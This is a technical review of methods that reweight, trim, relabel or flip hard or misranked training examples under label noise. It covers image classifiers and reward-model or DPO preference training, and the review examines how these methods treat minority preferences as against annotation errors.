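On Waterbirds, JTT did worse than ordinary training at a flip rate of 10%. At 30%, its average accuracy was 10.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned nearly the reverse of the true labels. For the weight that Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, the formula for JTT's score gap predicted this reversal at a flip rate of about 6%. In the experiment, it happened between 10% and 20%, a range consistent with annotator agreement studies of preference data.

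A developer who noticed the problem could choose a smaller weight. Oh and colleagues followed the original set-up for JTT, so their figures probably reflect settings chosen for clean labels.

Stromberg and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with two newer methods that retrain only a model's last layer. RAD trains a deliberately simple first model and gives extra weight to the examples that model gets wrong. SELF retrains only on the errors with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for both methods and for a third that uses every training image's group label to weight the groups equally.

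| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Equal weight for known groups | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |

With known groups, worst-group accuracy fell by only 7 points at a flip rate of 30%. Giving small groups more weight is therefore fairly safe under random noise, and the damage comes from using errors to identify those groups. SELF, which focuses most on high losses, failed first. Both methods failed even with a clean holdout set and settings chosen using group labels.

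The damage from label errors varies between datasets. On CelebA, RAD scored 81.8% at a flip rate of 10% and 0% at 20%. On CivilComments, it still scored 77.5% at 20% but fell to 54.4% at 30%, and on a dataset of coloured handwritten digits it lost less than 5 points in total. The 2026 result for AFR on Waterbirds fits the same pattern.

### Discarding the highest losses

If the very highest losses come mostly from errors, a developer could discard those examples and concentrate on the ones with the next highest losses. Zhai and colleagues call this method DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimization. At each training step, it sorts a batch by loss, drops the top fraction ε, and applies CVaR DRO or χ²-DRO to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, with ε = 1% and CVaR DRO's fraction α = 20%, it would drop the 10 pairs with the highest loss and train on the next 198.

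They tested DORO on three datasets without adding any wrong labels. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR DRO | CVaR DRO with trimming | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming helped in every case, though the gain for χ²-DRO on CelebA was well within the margin of error. There is little to gain on COMPAS, because the worst group's accuracy under ordinary training is only half a point below the average.

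On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as the fraction of examples trimmed, ε, increased to 0.5%, then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA's labels are wrong and that the best ε matches the noise rate. Accuracy could also have fallen because heavier trimming removed members of the smallest group in their test, which makes up only about 0.8% of the images.

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, object that DORO assumes outliers have higher losses than minority examples, and where that is false it discards the minority examples it should protect. In the example of 10,000 pairs, suppose DORO drops 1,710 pairs, the number with flipped labels. If flipped labels have no higher loss than other misranked pairs, it will drop about 230 of the 500 minority pairs. It will also miss about 358 flipped labels,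 which will be among the 519 highest-loss pairs left and receive the extra weight.

Flipped labels may well have higher losses on easy pairs, where the model is confident. On close pairs, a flipped label has a loss only slightly above log 2, while a minority preference that contradicts a large majority has a much higher loss. DORO would then drop the minority preference first.

DORO comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is weak at the noise levels of preference data. Let α be the smallest group's share of the data, ε the share of outliers, and σ² an upper limit on the average squared loss over clean examples. Zhai and colleagues prove that no group's average loss exceeds the larger of

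3 × (the CVaR loss after trimming) and (3σ / α) × √(ε / (1 − ε)).

Even without DORO, no group's average loss can exceed σ / √α, because otherwise its squared losses alone would raise the average squared loss over all the data above σ². The theorem can give a tighter bound only when ε / (1 − ε) is less than α / 9. For a minority that makes up 5% of the data, this requires fewer than about 0.55% of labels to be wrong.

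A developer also has to choose how much to trim. Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with group labels, and none of the alternatives they tried without group labels was satisfactory.

### Groups that a simple rule can describe

Another approach gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can describe, which excludes most sets of random errors. Listing which 10% of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images have flipped labels takes about 2,250 bits, whereas a rule such as "waterbirds on land" takes very few.

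*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* turns this into a limit on an adversary, a second network that chooses the training weights. For each example, the adversary receives the main model's internal features and the label, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise

average of (loss − η) × weight − penalty for complexity,

while the main model minimises the weighted loss. Without the penalty, the best strategy for the adversary is to give full weight to every example whose loss exceeds the threshold η, much as CVaR DRO does. The penalty forces the weights to follow a simple pattern. In one version, the adversary is a linear rule and the penalty is the sum of its squared coefficients.

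On clean labels, the method roughly matched JTT, with worst-group accuracies of 86.3% to 86.4% on Waterbirds (JTT: 86.6%) and 80.4% to 80.9% on CelebA (JTT: 81.3%). With training labels flipped at random, it did clearly better than JTT and CVaR DRO on both datasets. In a synthetic dataset with flipped labels, JTT mostly upweighted the flipped examples, while the constrained adversary upweighted only minority examples. Loosening the constraint on Waterbirds and CelebA made the results resemble those of CVaR DRO.

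However, a simple rule can still describe many label errors, because the adversary sees the label as well as the features. One such rule is that the image looks like a waterbird but the label is "landbird". On preference data, the equivalent rule would be that the chosen response contains an obvious mistake. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that if the adversary can separate wrong labels from the rest despite the constraint, the main model will end up memorising noise. The experiments suggest that a tight enough constraint can prevent this on images, but a developer has to tune it. When the researchers tuned it for average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to about 69%, while JTT's fell to 62.7% with the same tuning criterion.

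Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, also train a second network to find groups, but require each group to have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. On the original labels, their method had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on MultiNLI and 73.5% on CivilComments, compared with 64.4% and 61.5% for JTT, when neither method used group labels. The constraint would not exclude a group of mislabelled examples if errors were equally common in both directions and the classes were balanced, because that group would have a balanced mix of labels too.

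### Clustering by gradient

Zeng and colleagues propose a method called GraSP, which looks for groups among the gradients of individual examples. For a logistic regression classifier with features x, weights w, offset b and a label y of 0 or 1, an example's gradient is

(σ(w·x + b) − y) × (x, 1).

The first factor is the prediction error, so examples shrink towards zero when the model predicts them correctly and with confidence, and keep their position in feature space when the model gets them badly wrong. GraSP then runs DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that treats dense regions as groups and isolated points as outliers. GraSP drops the outliers and trains with group DRO on the inferred groups.

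The researchers scored the inferred groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for random guesses. On a synthetic dataset, GraSP scored 0.69 both before and after they flipped 5% of the labels, while an older method that clusters features and losses fell from 0.60 to 0.46. On Waterbirds, GraSP scored 0.75, and its score was identical to four decimal places when they flipped 2% of the labels and distorted another 3% of the images. An exact match is hard to explain after so many changes, so the synthetic result is the safer evidence. Both noise rates are also far lower than the 10% to 20% that may apply to preference labels.

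For a reward model, the gradient has a similar form. If the last layer computes a score r = w·h from a response's internal representation h, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w is

−(1 − σ(d)) × (h_chosen − h_rejected).

Two labels that favour the same response in the same pair have identical gradients, even if one annotator misclicked and the other would make the same choice again. Clustering can therefore help only if errors and minority preferences occur on different kinds of pairs. A group that consistently prefers short answers would produce many misranked pairs whose gradients point in a similar direction, and GraSP might find the group. A small group with unusual views on many unrelated topics would produce scattered gradients, and GraSP would discard them as outliers.

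### Using uncertainty in place of loss

A model's loss on an example depends on the label, but its uncertainty does not. Oh and colleagues therefore select examples by the entropy of the model's prediction. If p is the probability the model gives to one of two answers, the entropy is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 0.5. In a simplified model of a dataset with many features, they prove that the most uncertain examples are mainly those on which the shortcuts fail, and that wrong labels are no more common among them than in the data overall. Among high-loss examples, wrong labels are more common than that.

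In practice, a network can memorise wrong labels or become overconfident, so the researchers train the first model with a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels, penalise confident predictions, and average several versions of the network saved during training. They then train a second model on the original data plus extra copies of the uncertain examples. At a flip rate of 30%, the second model's worst-group accuracy was 81.8% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, far above JTT's. With clean Waterbirds labels, it scored 82.8%, slightly below JTT's 84.6%.

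They also ran a test on data about how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which is valuable because the errors come from unreliable measurements and were not added artificially. On one dataset, training with extra copies of the highest-loss examples increased the worst group's mean squared error from 0.860 to 1.196. Their uncertainty method reduced it to 0.785, though this gain was smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training.

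On preference data, a method that favours uncertain pairs would favour near-ties, on which people have little preference. For a well-calibrated reward model, the entropy is 0.69 where labels split evenly, 0.50 where they split 80 to 20, and 0.20 where they split 95 to 5. Oh and colleagues suggest separating uncertainty due to noise in the data from uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge, which might distinguish a near-tie from an unusual pair that the model hasn't learned to judge.

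Uncertainty weights cannot change the outcome of a direct conflict between two groups. If 80 people prefer A and 20 prefer B on the same kind of pair, the method gives all 100 labels the same extra weight, and the best-fitting score gap between A and B remains log 4. This avoids JTT's reversal of the majority preference, which helps if the 20 labels are errors, but it gives the minority no more influence if those labels are real preferences. The method is therefore better suited to shortcut-conflicting pairs than to minority preferences.

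### Correcting labels from their neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues try to correct the labels before looking for errors. Their method, label spreading, replaces each example's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. If 30% of labels are wrong at random and all 15 neighbours belong to the same true class, the majority label is wrong only about 5% of the time.

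At a flip rate of 30%, one round of label spreading raised RAD's worst-group accuracy from 19.5% to 86.9% on Waterbirds and from 0% to 79.5% on CelebA. It hardly lowered accuracy when the labels were clean. However, the representations came from a model trained on clean labels and separated the classes well. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that representations learned from noisy labels are usually good enough, but their main experiments don't test this.

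On the coloured digits, classes formed several small clusters, some close to the opposite class. There, using too many neighbours or too many rounds of voting spread wrong labels to correct examples.

The method assumes that similar examples should have the same label, so it would erase a minority preference. If 20% of people prefer the shorter response in some kind of pair, about 20% of the labels on similar pairs will favour it, but a vote among 15 neighbours would favour it only 0.4% of the time. The cleaned data would show near-unanimous support for the longer response, and a reward model trained on it would look more accurate if the developer had cleaned the test labels in the same way.

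### Weights learned from a clean target set

The method with the strongest results under heavy noise uses outside information about the groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) trains a model on most of the data, then learns a weight for each example in a held-back portion, such as 10%. A small target set with correct class and group labels guides those weights.

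The method relies on the influence function, which estimates how the loss on the target set would change if an example had slightly more weight:

influence of example i = −(gradient of the target loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of example i's loss).

Here H is the Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A negative influence means that giving the example more weight would reduce the target loss, so the method increases its weight. If the influence is positive, the method decreases the weight. The method puts most emphasis on the target groups with the highest loss, retrains the last layer with the new example weights, and repeats. Calculating H takes little compute because only the last layer changes. Leaving H out reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.5%.

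The learned weights help explain why flipping up to 40% of the held-back labels did so little damage. On Waterbirds, almost all mislabelled minority images received weights close to zero, while most correctly labelled minority images received more weight than majority images. JTT would give mislabelled and correctly labelled images the same extra weight if its first model got them wrong. The learned weights differ because the target set contains correctly labelled minority examples, and training on a wrong label makes the model fit those examples less well.

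The flips affected only the held-back labels, so the model had already learned its features from the original labels. A preference dataset usually has no clean portion like this. A developer would also have to decide whose preferences belong in the target set and confirm that those people would still endorse them. The method could then find other labels that agree with theirs, but it would not find a minority that nobody had included.

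### Noise-aware training and small groups

Reweighting can mistake errors for a minority group, and methods that protect against errors can mistake a minority group for errors. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested three training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. They used a modified version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and created two groups by inverting some of the images. The smaller group made up 30% of the data.

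The experiment measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration held up for the larger group as long as fewer than about 25% of the training labels were wrong, but it changed for the smaller group even at low error rates. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so its results can't be compared directly with those above. They suggest, though, that a method can appear robust overall while failing a group that makes up almost a third of the data.

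Ordinary models showed a similar difference. Across several datasets about income, employment and online comments, Adebayo and colleagues found that flipping as few as 5% of training labels could noticeably change calibration for the smallest group. Since they flipped labels uniformly, both groups had about the same share of errors. Calibration for the smaller group was probably affected more because the model had fewer correct labels from that group to learn from.

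Errors in test labels also affected the smallest groups most. On one income prediction task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%, although the model stayed the same. A developer who checks a reward model on noisy test labels could therefore misjudge its performance on the groups the check was meant to protect.

The simplest way to remove noise from preference data is to drop every pair that a first model misranks. In the example of 10,000 pairs, this would remove 90% of the flipped labels and only 5% of the majority's correct labels, but 60% of the minority's pairs. The minority's share of the data would fall from 5% to 2.6%. Overall accuracy could easily rise because the training set would have far fewer errors, so the developer might see no sign of a problem.

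### Disagreement that looks like a group

A random label flip is equally likely on an easy image and a hard one. Adebayo and colleagues note that such artificial noise may not represent real label errors. Disagreement about preferences isn't uniform. Lv and colleagues' experts disagreed more about the arts than about law. If independent errors explained all this disagreement, each expert would err on about 15% of law pairs and 21% of arts pairs.

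Even a perfect reward model would then have an average loss of about 0.41 on the law pairs and 0.51 on the arts pairs, so an adversary limited to simple rules could keep giving extra weight to prompts about the arts. Near-ties have an even higher loss, and the adversary might be able to find many of them with a simple measure of similarity between the two responses.

If the rule uses only the prompt and the two responses, it gives correct and wrong labels on arts pairs the same extra weight. The model's ranking of those pairs should then stay the same, and the main drawback is that other topics get less weight. The danger is greater if the rule also uses the annotator's choice, because it could then pick out the less common label within a topic and would reverse the ranking if it gave that label enough weight.

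Concentrated disagreement also undermines the other remedies. GraSP identifies outliers by their isolation, but many errors of the same kind, such as preferring a confidently stated falsehood, could form a dense cluster that GraSP would treat as a group. Label spreading can make a very slight preference look strong. If 52% of the labels in a neighbourhood favour the more formal response, a vote among enough neighbours would give nearly all those pairs the same label, and the fitted score gap would grow from 0.08 to a large value.

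A real minority may be just as concentrated. If some annotators always prefer short answers when a question is simple and factual, a simple rule or a search for similar gradients could find their pairs. But either method could select the same kind of pair if all annotators occasionally skimmed the longer answers and missed details.

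## Experiments on hard and misranked preference pairs

In the image and text experiments, researchers knew which labels they had corrupted. Preference datasets already contain disagreement, and nobody knows which labels are errors. Since 2024, researchers have tried emphasising, discounting, flipping and dropping the pairs that are hard for a model. Most wanted to improve the language model overall, so few measured the effect on minority groups.

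Many of these studies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives a response y to a prompt x the implicit reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model produces the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. DPO then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on these rewards, so it can misrank a pair just as a reward model can. Below, p is the probability σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) that either kind of model gives to the annotator's label. A misranked pair has p below 0.5.

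The experiments often use two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. Both report a win rate, the share of the model's answers that the judge prefers. Because a single judge decides every comparison, a model could get worse for a minority group without its win rate falling.

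### Two opposite weightings of the loss

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained reward models with a loss that favours hard pairs, while Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, changed the DPO loss to favour pairs the model already ranks correctly. Both adapt the focal loss, which researchers developed for recognising objects in images. The main terms are:

AdaJudge: loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

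FocalPO: loss = −p^γ log p

The constant γ sets the strength of the weighting, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss in both cases. Miao and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the base model. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 0.05.

The weight changes with p during training, so it also affects the gradient. Differentiating each loss with respect to the score gap gives the pull on a pair, which is 1 − p for the ordinary loss:

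AdaJudge: pull = (1 − p)^γ × (1 − p − γ p log p)

FocalPO: pull = p^γ × (1 − p) × (1 + γ log p)

| | Ordinary loss | AdaJudge, γ = 0.9 | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at p = 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Weight at p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Pull at p = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Pull at p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Pull at 0.1 divided by pull at 0.9 | 9 | 43 | 7 |

FocalPO changes DPO much less than its description suggests. A pair with p = 0.1 still has about seven times the pull of a pair with p = 0.9. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the pull as highest for score gaps near zero, but at γ = 0.05 the formula puts the peak at p ≈ 0.1, a gap of about −2.2. Only badly misranked pairs lose much of their pull, which at p = 0.001 falls from 1.00 under DPO to 0.46.

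According to Liu, Yu and colleagues, Chen and others had found in 2024 that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks at the start, even though its gradient emphasises them. FocalPO spends less effort on those pairs. They tested it on two models. For Mistral-7B, the data was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a reward model called ArmoRM had judged them. FocalPO beat DPO on every measure:

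| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 18.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FocalPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 47.5% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO | 49.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested the weighting on its own. The model did worse than plain DPO with the factor (1 − p)^γ and better with p^γ. However, they used γ = 1 for the first factor and 0.05 for the second. At γ = 1, a pair with p = 0.1 has about 52 times the gradient weight of a pair with p = 0.9, compared with 9 times under plain DPO. The comparison is evidence against strong emphasis on hard pairs, but it does not show whether mild emphasis would hurt.

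*AdaJudge* does not include such a test. Miao and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series. With Qwen3-8B, their full method raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.1% on RM-Bench, which tests reward models on chat, mathematics, code and safety. But the method also changes how the reward model combines information from different parts of a response. The gain can't be credited to the focal term, because the baselines were trained with the same loss and the ablations remove only parts of the architecture.

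Results on the hard subset of RM-Bench give little sign that the loss solved the problem of hard pairs. Every model that Miao and colleagues trained ranked fewer than 44% of the subset's pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

They also multiply each pair's loss by the square root of how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. A near-tie that the annotator marked as a slight preference therefore gets less weight, even if the model misranks it. Recording preference strength takes little effort and addresses one of the sources of disagreement that error-based reweighting amplifies, but it doesn't help when an annotator confidently mislabels a pair.

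### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that hard pairs damage training even when their labels are correct. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and computed its loss on each pair in the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that every pair had a loss. They did this for three random splits and averaged each pair's three losses.

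Pairs that were hard in one training run tended to be hard in the others. The researchers followed 300 test pairs through 40 runs, covering four models and ten subsets of the training data for each, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order. We can't infer from this consistency why a pair is hard, because a label that contradicts most others on similar pairs will be hard to learn in every run, whether it is a mistake or a minority preference.

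Gao and colleagues' main experiment used Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-dpo-mix-7k as datasets. When the models trained on pairs in order from easy to hard, their win rates fell once they reached the hardest pairs, by an average of 9.4% on UltraFeedback. Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of the Argilla data, worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order.

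Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest pairs. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off using results on the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. Win rates also rose on Arena-Hard, a better check, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

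The best share of the Argilla data to keep rose from 64% for a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs exceed a small model's capacity. If the extra pairs had all been mislabelled, they should not have helped a larger model, so this is some evidence that hard pairs contain useful information. But the difference is only about 1,200 pairs, and the estimates come from the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results.

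Another group had mixed results when they ran Selective DPO themselves. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used GPT-4.1 as the judge and obtained these AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Model and data | DPO | Selective DPO | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
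| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla data | 12.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.3% | 1.1% | 19.5% | 3.3% |

On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, the win rate nearly doubled but the length-controlled win rate fell slightly, so longer answers probably explain most of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. The collapse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could be due to poor settings in the rerun. Even so, dropping hard pairs does not reliably improve results across models and datasets.

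Language models supplied the ratings in both UltraFeedback and the Argilla data, so neither dataset can show what happens to a minority of human annotators. The experiments test whether hard pairs help a model match a judge. A developer who applied the same rule to human labels would remove many minority preferences along with the errors, as in the earlier example of 10,000 pairs.

### Flipping the labels a model rejects

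Flipping a label goes further than dropping the pair, because it replaces the annotator's choice with the model's. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested flipping on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten score gaps (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though every model had trained on them.

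In one of these pairs, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice. The average gap was −5.86, and the label looks like an error. In a pair with an average gap of almost zero, both responses asked the user what kind of running programme they wanted, which looks like a near-tie.

Wang and colleagues compared the original labels with GPT-4's on groups of 500 validation pairs. The labels matched on 95.6% of the pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of those with the most negative gaps. The researchers then divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, while models trained on the next two were right about half the time. Flipping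 the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful for training.

In an appendix to *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a similar test. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on all the human labels, then flipped every label that conflicted with its scores. That changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on the original and flipped labels, and a judge model compared its answers before and after DPO.

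*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports two tests of flipping preference labels, both with weaker results. In one, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and Mistral-7B's performance still fell when training reached them. In the other, they flipped the UltraFeedback labels that contradicted ArmoRM's rankings, which gave small gains.

| Study | Data | Labels flipped | Result |
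|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Lowest 20% by average score gap | Higher reward-model accuracy on validation pairs |
| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 25%, all those the reward model rejected | Win rate up from 51.0% to 55.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | TL;DR | 20%, all those the reward model rejected | Win rate up from 59.4% to 60.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Argilla data | Hardest 40% by loss | Performance still fell on the hardest pairs |
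| Gao and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Those ArmoRM rejected | Win rate up from 12.5% to 13.1% (Mistral-7B) and 15.5% to 15.9% (Llama-3-8B) |

### Why flipping helped in some studies

The dataset is the best-supported explanation for the difference in gains. Both clear gains come from HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Xu and colleagues used the same models and procedure on both of their datasets, except for one training constant that they set separately for each. The gain was 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts, the 0.8-point gain could easily be chance. The UltraFeedback gains were also small.

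The threshold probably contributed. Flipping all the selected labels corrects the wrong ones but spoils the right ones, so it improves the labels only when more than half of them are wrong. For the hardest 40% of a dataset, that requires more than 20% of all its labels to be wrong, even if every error falls among those pairs. For the lowest 20%, it requires more than 10%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4, flipping the lowest group of 500 would raise agreement from 16.4% to 83.6%, but flipping the group near zero would lower it from 54.4% to 45.6%.

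This arithmetic also weakens Gao and colleagues' conclusion, which they infer from the failed flip, that label errors are not the main cause of the damage. Suppose 15% of the Argilla labels were wrong and all of them were among the hardest 40% of pairs. Errors would then make up 37.5% of those pairs before flipping and 62.5% afterwards, so flipping would make the data worse even if the original errors had caused the whole drop in performance.

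There is less evidence about the effect of model size. Gao and colleagues varied it when they dropped pairs, but none of these studies varied it when flipping them. The largest gain in win rate came with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the failed flip with a 7-billion-parameter one. A small model might gain more because it can't learn the hard pairs as labelled, but we can't tell from this comparison because the datasets also differed.

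None of the gains shows that the flipped labels were errors. In the divided population described earlier, flipping the misranked labels would erase a real preference for B and make the data unanimous for A. A judge that shares the majority's preference would rate the result as improved or unchanged. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the judge's instructions were to give the ranking that most humans would give. GPT-4's disagreement with the most negative pairs doesn't show that those labels were errors either, because GPT-4 may also share the majority's view.

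One result from Wang and colleagues suggests that flipping labels removed more than random error. Reward models trained without flipping did better on the original validation labels than those trained with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise, but a model can't predict random mistakes in labels it has never seen. The annotators' choices therefore probably contained a repeated pattern that flipping removed. The pattern could be a minority preference, a shared bias or a conflict between the two aims of HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the final language models, the method's advantage was larger for harmful prompts than for helpful ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such a conflict may be why.

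Reward models trained on corrected labels were also steadier on two other evaluation sets, one labeled by GPT-4 and one limited to pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original annotators. But the second set excludes every pair where an annotator disagreed with GPT-4, so results on it can't show whether the correction harmed people with unusual preferences.

### Checking labels before giving them more weight

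Xu and colleagues' main method uses a reward model to choose which pairs a person should check. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. The pairs with low or negative score gaps are the most likely to be mislabelled, so people relabel some of them. The next reward model trains on the relabelled pairs, each repeated four times, together with the pairs whose labels seem most reliable, and the process repeats.

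This resembles JTT in that pairs a model finds doubtful get extra weight, but a second opinion on each label comes first. In an ablation with labels from GPT-4o mini, the reward model's accuracy changed as follows after five rounds:

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no removal of doubtful pairs | 75.8% | 76.0% |
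| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without new labels, the reward model hardly improved on the labels it started with. Human labels alone also added little, because there were too few to outweigh the wrong labels still in the data. In a separate comparison, repeating each human label four times worked better than repeating it eight times or not at all.

The size of the improvement should be interpreted cautiously because the "human" labels were the dataset's own labels after the flipping described above, which Xu and colleagues treated as the truth throughout. Their final reward model for HH-RLHF reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with about two thirds for the ordinary reward models mentioned earlier, which were trained on the original labels. Flipping had already removed the labels that are hardest for a reward model to predict, which probably explains much of the difference. Real annotators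 would keep the original label on some doubtful pairs, and the labels on others would depend on who checked them.

### Training differently on near-ties

Dropping, flipping and reweighting hard pairs all treat their labels as more or less credible. MixDPO, a method by Pang and colleagues, instead changes what the model learns from these pairs. It counts a pair as hard when a language model gave the two responses similar ratings, so the model being trained doesn't necessarily misrank it.

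The worry about near-ties is that DPO can fail in a specific way called likelihood displacement. DPO only has to widen the gap between two responses, so it can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further. When the responses are nearly identical, pushing down one tends to push down the other. MixDPO avoids this by using ordinary supervised fine-tuning for near-ties. The model learns to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one:

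- if the rating difference is at least τ: loss = −log p
- if it is below τ: loss = −(average log probability of each token in the chosen response)

Training begins with the clear pairs, in order from easy to hard, and ends with the near-ties. With τ = 0.5, 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs went to the second loss. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% under DPO to 14.4%, and its raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 36.7%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5.1% to 7.7%, and its Arena-Hard win rate hardly changed (10.0% to 10.2%).

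The threshold τ had a large effect. With τ = 1.5, about half the pairs went to fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, well below plain DPO. MixDPO is therefore better evidence for handling a small set of near-ties separately than for avoiding comparisons in general.

Imitation has one advantage over flipping for a minority. If people split 80 to 20 between two similar answers, the model learns to imitate both kinds, in roughly those proportions. But it also learns to imitate answers that annotators chose by mistake. A separate reward model can't use the technique directly, because it scores responses rather than writing them.

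### Selecting by error within a known group

The studies above don't record which annotators belong to a minority. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, to build a separate reward model for each of seven countries. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, whose preferences they treated as the majority's.

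Their method, SCPO, starts from a global reward model trained on broad preference data. For each country, it keeps mainly the pairs on which the global model disagrees with the country's annotators. It then multiplies each pair's loss by

min(exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β), 1),

where the scores come from the global model and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair that the global model ranks correctly has a weight of 1, while a misranked pair with p = 0.1 has a weight of 1/9. SCPO thus selects pairs by error but discounts the largest errors.

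Oh, Deepak and colleagues also tested the two parts separately and tried the opposite weighting, which emphasises large disagreements. With β = 1, this weighting multiplies the loss of a pair with p = 0.1 by 9, which makes it the closest method to JTT in these studies.

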